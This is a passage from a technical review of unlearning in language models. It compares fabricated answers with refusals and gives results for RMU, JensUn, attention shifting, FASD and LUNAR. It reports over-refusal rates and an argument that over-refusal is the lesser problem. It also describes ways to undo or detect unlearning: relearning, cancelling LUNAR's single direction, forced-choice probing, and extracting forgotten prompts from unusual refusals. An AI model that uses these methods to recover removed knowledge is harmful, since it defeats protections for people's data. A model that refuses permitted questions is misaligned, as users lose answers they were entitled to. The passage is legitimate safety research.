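| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 0.585, 0.574 |

The original models gave no lowest-grade answers to the keyword questions and almost none to the others. After RMU, the model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, although its MMLU score had hardly changed.

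The search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, so the 98.7% doesn't mean that the model would fail on almost any question. For RMU, the final set had just 75 questions. The keyword questions are a fairer sample because nobody chose them for their effect on the unlearned model, but between a third and three quarters of the answers to them were still very poor.

None of these methods trains on plausible falsehoods, though LLMU comes closest because it trains on random, mismatched replies. It also caused the largest drop on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.70 to 5.08. Ko and colleagues suspect that the random replies disturbed more general concepts. But LLMU failed on far fewer keyword questions than gradient ascent with a retain term.

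Ko and colleagues tried two repairs, and neither fully worked. Training the LLMU model on the questions they had found improved its answers but brought back harmful replies. When the training copied the original model's output probabilities, the share of harmful replies rose from zero to 90%. They also tried adding the questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. No harmful replies returned, but after each of three rounds, a new search found questions on which the model gave answers of the lowest grade 87% to 95% of the time.

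A similar search on a fabricating model would need a different grader, one that checks facts, because a fluent statement that Rantzau is in New York might get a good grade for quality.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain why damage should gather near the forgotten content. Their experiments concern image classification, not language models, but they compare every result with a retrained reference. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reversed training on one forgotten example x_f raises the error on a retained example x_q, relative to retraining, by approximately

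$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

The product in angle brackets measures how closely the two examples align in the model's representation, σ² is the noise in the data, and c doesn't depend on the retained example. If all examples have length 1, a retained example with an alignment of 0.9 has nine times as much extra error as one with an alignment of 0.3.

They found the same pattern when an image classifier had to forget half of its training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, its accuracy on the remaining couch pictures was only 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained reference model. Average accuracy on all retained training images barely reflected this loss, at 98.6% compared with the reference's 99.9%.

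Dolgova and Stich trace much of the problem to training targets that differ from what a retrained model would predict. Their retrained model still recognised 47.4% of the removed couches, because it had learned from other couches. Random labels teach the classifier something different, and the error spreads to similar images. Dolgova and Stich instead trained a small network on the retained images most similar to the removed ones and used its predictions as labels. Across three groups of couch images (retained, removed and new), their classifier differed from the retrained model by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the best competing method. Random labels came closer on new couches, though. The retrained model recognised 49.6% of them, the classifier trained on random labels 50.2%, and Dolgova and Stich's classifier 43.0%.

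If the same holds for language models, a false answer should do the least damage when it is the one a retrained model would have produced. "Berlin" would then be a safer false birthplace for Wattenbach than "Beijing", which fits badly with what else the model has learned about a German historian. The original *Who's Harry Potter* method is designed to produce answers of this kind, but instructing a model to make up different facts might not. If false answers close to the truth are easier to reverse, however, using them to limit damage might also weaken the forgetting.

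### What speaks for fabrication

Some fabrication methods have a much lower Retain Cost than others in RWKU+. On Llama, AltPO's was 0.61, less than half that of counterfactual fine-tuning and not much above the 0.54 of DPO toward a refusal. AltPO also produced the most forgetting of any method on that model. Consistent passages also improved forgetting but didn't restore retained knowledge.

Changes in training may prevent some of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 with *self-distillation*, which penalises a model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned almost as many new facts. In unlearning, the earlier copy can still state that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, so matching its outputs about him would preserve the fact meant to be removed. A developer would have to apply the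 penalty only to other subjects, and none of these experiments tested that.

Refusal training also has side effects. In the RWKU+ experiments, refusal-trained models lost accuracy on retained facts mainly when asked direct questions, which suggests that they declined questions they could still have answered. Gu and colleagues found a larger problem with one refusal method, which reduced Zephyr's success at following instructions from 99.0% to 26.6%, although their second model stayed at 100%.

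Ye and colleagues argue that over-refusal is still the lesser problem because further training on unrelated knowledge can partly correct it, while making a model more truthful usually takes a lot of training. They didn't compare how much training the two corrections need.

Fabrication also takes more preparation, because someone has to produce the false answers before training and check them if they need to be consistent. The training itself is quick, at about 10 minutes per person for counterfactual fine-tuning and 11 for AltPO, compared with 8 for gradient ascent and 2 for refusal tuning. Ye and colleagues could check birthplaces and family relationships because these fit into a fixed profile, but they acknowledge that open-ended text is much harder to check. For example, if Wattenbach's birthplace is changed to Berlin, his childhood home, his first school and the parish that recorded his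 baptism may all have to be changed to match.

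## Refusal as an alternative and what it leaves exposed

A model that says it has no information about Wilhelm Wattenbach doesn't have to invent a childhood home or first school for him. Its answer can't mislead anyone about his life, and its training examples can't contradict each other because they all give the same answer. But the model may still rank Rantzau, his true birthplace, second behind the refusal. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, forgotten names came back faster in models trained to refuse than in models trained by suppression. Newer methods try to make refusal last longer and do less damage.

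### A gentler push toward "No idea"

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer every forget-set question with "No idea". The training target repeats this phrase until it is as long as the true answer. JensUn differs from earlier refusal methods mainly in its loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

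P is the model's prediction for the next token, and Q assigns all probability to the target's next token. A second term uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model.

This loss can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, per token. The usual fine-tuning loss, −ln q, has no upper limit as the target token's probability q approaches zero. The two losses also push on the model with different force. Singh and colleagues calculated the total size of the gradient on the logits, which is 2(1 − q) for the usual loss and, for JensUn,

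$$q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

| Probability of the target token | Usual loss | Its push | JensUn loss | Its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

At the start of training, the model almost never answers "No idea", so the gradient of the usual loss is close to its maximum. The retain term doesn't counteract it yet, because the model still matches the original. Singh and colleagues found that this early imbalance damaged the model's answers to general requests and that further training didn't repair them. JensUn's gradient starts near zero and grows as the refusal becomes more probable, which gives the retain term time to counteract side effects. The balance between the two terms probably matters more than the small size of JensUn's early gradient, because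 the optimiser used in the experiments rescales gradients.

### What JensUn forgets

Singh and colleagues built a test from 100 questions about five historical events that Llama 3.2 3B had learned about in pretraining, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on 15 rewordings of the question, each asked both alone and after three other questions with answers. By this standard, the original model recalled 76% of the facts and the JensUn model recalled none.

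Average accuracy on related events fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. An automated judge compared the model's replies to general instructions with the original model's. The win rate was 0.48, where 0.50 means equal quality. Training toward the same phrase with KL divergence removed almost as much (1% remained) but lowered the win rate to 0.36.

Famous people were harder to remove. When Phi-3 Mini was made to forget ten people from the RWKU benchmark, accuracy on reworded direct questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, and on fill-in-the-blank sentences from 91.0% to 16.3%. Accuracy on related subjects also fell, from about 60% to 41–42%. Ordinary refusal tuning, at the benchmark's default settings, preserved accuracy on related subjects but left accuracy on the direct questions about the ten people at 74.8%.

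Over-refusal was limited on the historical events. Of 4,000 answers to questions about related events, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were repeated fragments of a refusal. The rate varied by subject, from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for subjects close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. These questions came from the retain set used in training, so over-refusal could be more common on questions the model was not trained on.

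The choice of phrase mattered little for forgetting. With "Don't know that" as the target, the model again gave none of the forgotten answers, and its win rate was 0.44.

### The same refusal, with very different recovery

To test relearning, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned models on either 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions or the 400 retain-set questions. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts that the models could state, judged by the same strict standard.

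| Method and length of unlearning | Before | After general-knowledge training | After retain-set training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "No idea" with KL divergence, 200 steps | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| "No idea" with KL divergence, 400 steps | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1 | 48 | 53 |

JensUn and the KL version started from the same model and trained toward the same phrase, so their output probabilities started equally far from the target. That distance therefore can't explain why, after 400 steps of unlearning, the KL version regained about half the facts in the harder test and JensUn almost none. The shape of the loss may explain the difference, but JensUn also used a learning rate more than three times as high, and earlier experiments showed that learning rate alone can determine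 whether forgetting lasts.

JensUn also withstood training on part of the forget set. After 1,000 steps on the questions about two of the five events, the model answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Rounding the weights of the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits restored nothing.

All these scores come from written answers, which don't show whether the correct answer is still the model's second most likely one. The closest check supplied the first letters of the correct answer along with the question, such as "Per" for Perboewatan, the part of Krakatoa that erupted. The JensUn model still gave no correct answers. This is encouraging, but a strong tendency to write "No idea" could also override such a hint. That tendency would be less likely to affect a forced choice among several names.

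### Turning attention away from the fact

Another way to avoid invented answers is to alter attention, the mechanism through which the model draws on earlier tokens. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *attention shifting*, which trains the model to attend less to the words that carry the forgotten fact.

The method first hides each word in turn and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes, in order to find the important words. It then calculates a new set of attention weights:

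$$\hat a_{j} = \frac{a_{j}\,(1-\lambda I_j)}{\sum_k a_{k}\,(1-\lambda I_k)}$$

Here a_j is the original attention to word j, I_j is 1 for an important word and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the reduction. Suppose the model gives "Wattenbach" an attention weight of 0.6 and two less important words 0.2 each. With λ = 0.9, the weight on "Wattenbach" falls to 0.13 and the others rise to 0.43 each. Small added modules are trained to reproduce these new weights. On retained text, the training instead strengthens attention to important words.

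Although the loss contains neither a false answer nor a refusal, the model replied "Nobody knows" when asked where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born. A rival method that works on the logits gave London instead of the correct answer, Brussels.

On TOFU, GPT-4 judged that none of the model's answers about forgotten authors contained invented facts or reproduced the forgotten content. When Tan and colleagues rephrased the questions or added noise to them, 5% to 7% of the answers contained invented facts. After forgetting five authors, the model still answered questions about other fictional authors with an accuracy of 0.76, slightly above the original model's, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell by only 0.03.

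GPT-4 counted an answer as a hallucination only if it was coherent and false, so the model could score a hallucination rate of zero by giving garbled answers instead of admitting ignorance. In one example, it began to give a forgotten author's date of birth and then produced garbled text. Counting refusals separately would show how often the model gave a useful reply.

The method also scored lower than some rivals on forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to the retrained reference. It scored 0.17, compared with 0.89 for the rival that invented a birthplace. Tan and colleagues argue that the measure is unsuitable here because a retrained model may guess, whereas they want a refusal or a minimal reply. Liu and colleagues' borrowed identities raised the same conflict between matching the reference and admitting ignorance.

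Tan and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the knowledge may remain inside the model and that fine-tuning on the forgotten data can restore it. Yang and colleagues also found that, after unlearning with gradient difference, the neurons that hide the truth were mainly in the parts of the model that control attention. Changing attention may therefore block access to a fact without removing it.

### What a refusing model still prefers

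Multiple-choice questions that don't allow a refusal can expose knowledge that a model still has when it answers "I don't know". In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) used such questions on models that handle both images and text. They taught Qwen3-VL 8B about invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, then asked it 120 questions about some of these people.

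The paper compares its own unlearning method, FASD, with two ways of making the model refuse without changing its weights. One is an instruction to answer only "I don't know", and the other is *steering*, which adds a refusal direction to the model's activations while it writes. The last column of the table shows the correct option's margin, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Correct when free to refuse (%) | Refused (%) | Correct when forced to choose (%) | Average margin |
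|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 0 | 64.2 | +1.30 |
| Instructed to refuse | 0 | 100 | 43.3 | −0.24 |
| Steered toward refusal | 0 | 92.5 | 45.8 | +0.16 |
| FASD | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.8 | −3.69 |

The refusing models still ranked the correct option highest on 43% to 46% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A gap that large over 120 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under steering, the correct option still scored slightly higher on average than the strongest wrong option.

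Both results show how much a refusal can conceal, and that a forced-choice question can fail to detect surviving knowledge. The two models' accuracy was only about half as far above chance as the original's, even though they still had everything the original had learned. Neither result measures what refusal training removes, because an instruction and steering can't remove anything from the weights.

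FASD trains the model to refuse and also lowers the probability of the true answer. To train refusal, it uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, which is instructed that it has no information about the person. The model being trained writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Chen and colleagues remove the true answer's tokens from those probabilities because the teacher tends to complete a name when given half of it. To lower the probability of the true answer, FASD applies the NPO loss only to the words that carry the answer, so in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood" it penalises only the name.

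They also trained versions that left out one part. Without the loss on the true answer, the model learned to refuse well but still chose the truth on 50.0% of forced-choice questions. This version is the closest in the study to ordinary refusal training, and its result supports the view that refusal can leave much of the knowledge in place. But without the refusal part, the figure was 58.3%, even closer to the original model's 64.2%. Neither part lowered the figure much without the other, so the results don't support the idea that one part removes the knowledge and the other teaches the model to refuse.

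A score of 15.8% is below chance, so an attacker might be able to find the correct answer by ruling out the model's favourite option. When Chen and colleagues tested this, discarding the top option and guessing among the rest scored 28.1%, and always picking the option at whichever rank worked best scored 30.0%. Neither is clearly better than guessing. DF-MCQ, an earlier method that flattens a model's choices between options, produced frequent refusals and near-chance accuracy on text questions.

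However, when the researchers reworded the questions and altered the photographs, the 8B FASD model chose the correct option 40.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the original model. On the smaller Qwen3-VL 4B, the figure was only 7.5%. The forgetting in the 8B model therefore seems partly tied to the pictures used in training.

### One direction that hides many facts

LUNAR makes a model refuse by changing a single weight matrix in one layer. After training, questions from the forget set produce activations like those the model has when it lacks an answer. The change is quick to learn and does little harm to the model's other answers.

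An independent test on Llama 2 7B found that the change had a very simple structure. The model had learned facts about invented legal contracts and then forgotten some of them with LUNAR. The difference between the matrix before and after unlearning was nearly *rank-one*, meaning that it was close to the product of two vectors:

$$\Delta W \approx u\,v^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\,h \approx (v \cdot h)\,u$$

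For any activation h, the change moves the layer's output along the same direction, u, by an amount that depends on the question. Cancelling this direction restored all the forgotten answers when the tester had both the original and the unlearned weights. Without the original weights, a similar approach restored 45% of them.

The facts must therefore have remained elsewhere in the model, with a single mechanism controlling access to all of them. The test covered only synthetic facts and changes to one layer, so knowledge might be harder to restore when it is real or when the changes are spread over several layers.

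False answers may not share this weakness. If unlearning changes the model's answer for Wattenbach's birthplace to Berlin and for another historian's to Vienna, one common direction can't produce both answers. But fabrication could still rely on a common direction that blocks the true answers, and no one has published the same test on a fabricating model.

### When the refusal gives away the secret

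Even a refusal that fully protects the answer can reveal that something was removed. Suppose a clinical assistant normally answers questions about a patient but refuses when someone mentions HIV treatment. The refusal suggests a connection between the patient and the treatment that the developer wanted to hide. If a legal assistant discusses two companies freely but refuses questions about a merger between them, a user may suspect that one is planned.

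Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an outsider could find such gaps without knowing what a model had forgotten. Their attacker could see only the model's written answers and had a set of questions that the developer had not tried to remove. A program used these questions to choose names and topics to ask about, and looked for unusual refusals.

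The experiments covered three models, three sets of facts and three unlearning methods (DPO, NPO and LUNAR). When a model had forgotten one person, or one pair of linked companies or people, the attack identified that person or pair in every run. It also reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the set of facts. On TOFU, this took 5,000 questions out of about 800,000 possible combinations.

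| Method | Forgotten questions found (%) | Reconstructed questions that were really forgotten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97 | 59 |
| NPO | 94 | 53 |
| LUNAR | 78 | 80 |

LUNAR's refusals were more closely confined to the forgotten questions, so the attack found fewer of the forgotten questions but also wrongly flagged fewer others. Hiding the answers successfully did not protect against the attack. On one set of facts, answers from models unlearned with NPO had no word overlap with the correct answers, but the attack still found 96% of the forgotten questions.

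Recovering a forgotten question does not reveal its answer, and the high figures partly reflect how predictable the questions were. An attacker who knows an author's name can rebuild many of them by putting it into a standard question such as "Where was this author born?" The language model that judged the reconstructions also counted one as correct if it had the same topic as a forgotten question, even if the wording differed. Between 32% and 42% of the reconstructed questions had never been in the forget set, so an attacker could not rely on them to show what had been forgotten.

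The attack also works only if the forgotten name appears in the attacker's questions. The lists of possible names had 24 to 223 entries, whereas a deployed chatbot may be able to answer questions about millions of people. When a model had forgotten two people, the attack ranked both at the top but sometimes got the number of forgotten people wrong, and it correctly reported between 83% and 100% of them.

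Refusing more broadly might hide which question the developer cared about, but it would also block harmless answers. Au and colleagues found that models already did this to some extent by accident. After a model forgot a link between two companies, it might also refuse questions about one of them and a third company. These extra refusals made the forgotten link harder to find, but not impossible.

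### Would a false answer hide the removal better?

A search for unusual refusals would probably miss a model that confidently answers "Berlin" when asked where Wattenbach was born, because a plausible town looks like any other answer to someone who doesn't already know the birthplace. Au and colleagues tested no fabrication method, but this argument resembles the one Mekala and colleagues made for AltPO, whose answers contained no more gibberish than those of a retrained model.

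Fabrication can leave other signs, though. The fabricating model that Sun and colleagues tested said "yes" to every birthplace, profession or other detail they proposed for the forgotten people. If it did so only for those people, its answers would identify them as clearly as a refusal. A model trained on several alternative answers may also give a different birthplace each time someone asks. Anyone who can look up one public fact about the person may notice that the model has it wrong.

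A more convincing fabrication does more harm to an honest user. To hide a patient's HIV treatment, a clinical assistant would have to deny it or name another treatment, and a doctor might then prescribe a drug that interacts badly with the real one. Ye and colleagues also found that training on false passages damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects more than training on refusals did, although refusal training caused some over-refusal.

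Au and colleagues suggest aiming instead to make the model's behaviour on forgotten subjects indistinguishable from its behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily require falsehoods. A model that says it lacks information about thousands of minor historians can say the same about Wattenbach without attracting attention. Some of the attack's results support this. On Gemma 7B, a simpler version that didn't merge similarly worded questions found the forgotten author in only half its runs. The failures came mostly from LUNAR, whose refusals there resembled the model's replies about unfamiliar names. The full attack still succeeded every time.

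Ordinary-looking ignorance would be less convincing for a celebrity, since a model that has information about other novelists but none about Stephen King is obviously unusual. It also works poorly when the developer removes only one fact about a person, because a model that describes Wattenbach's career in detail but has no information about his birthplace may draw attention to the missing fact.
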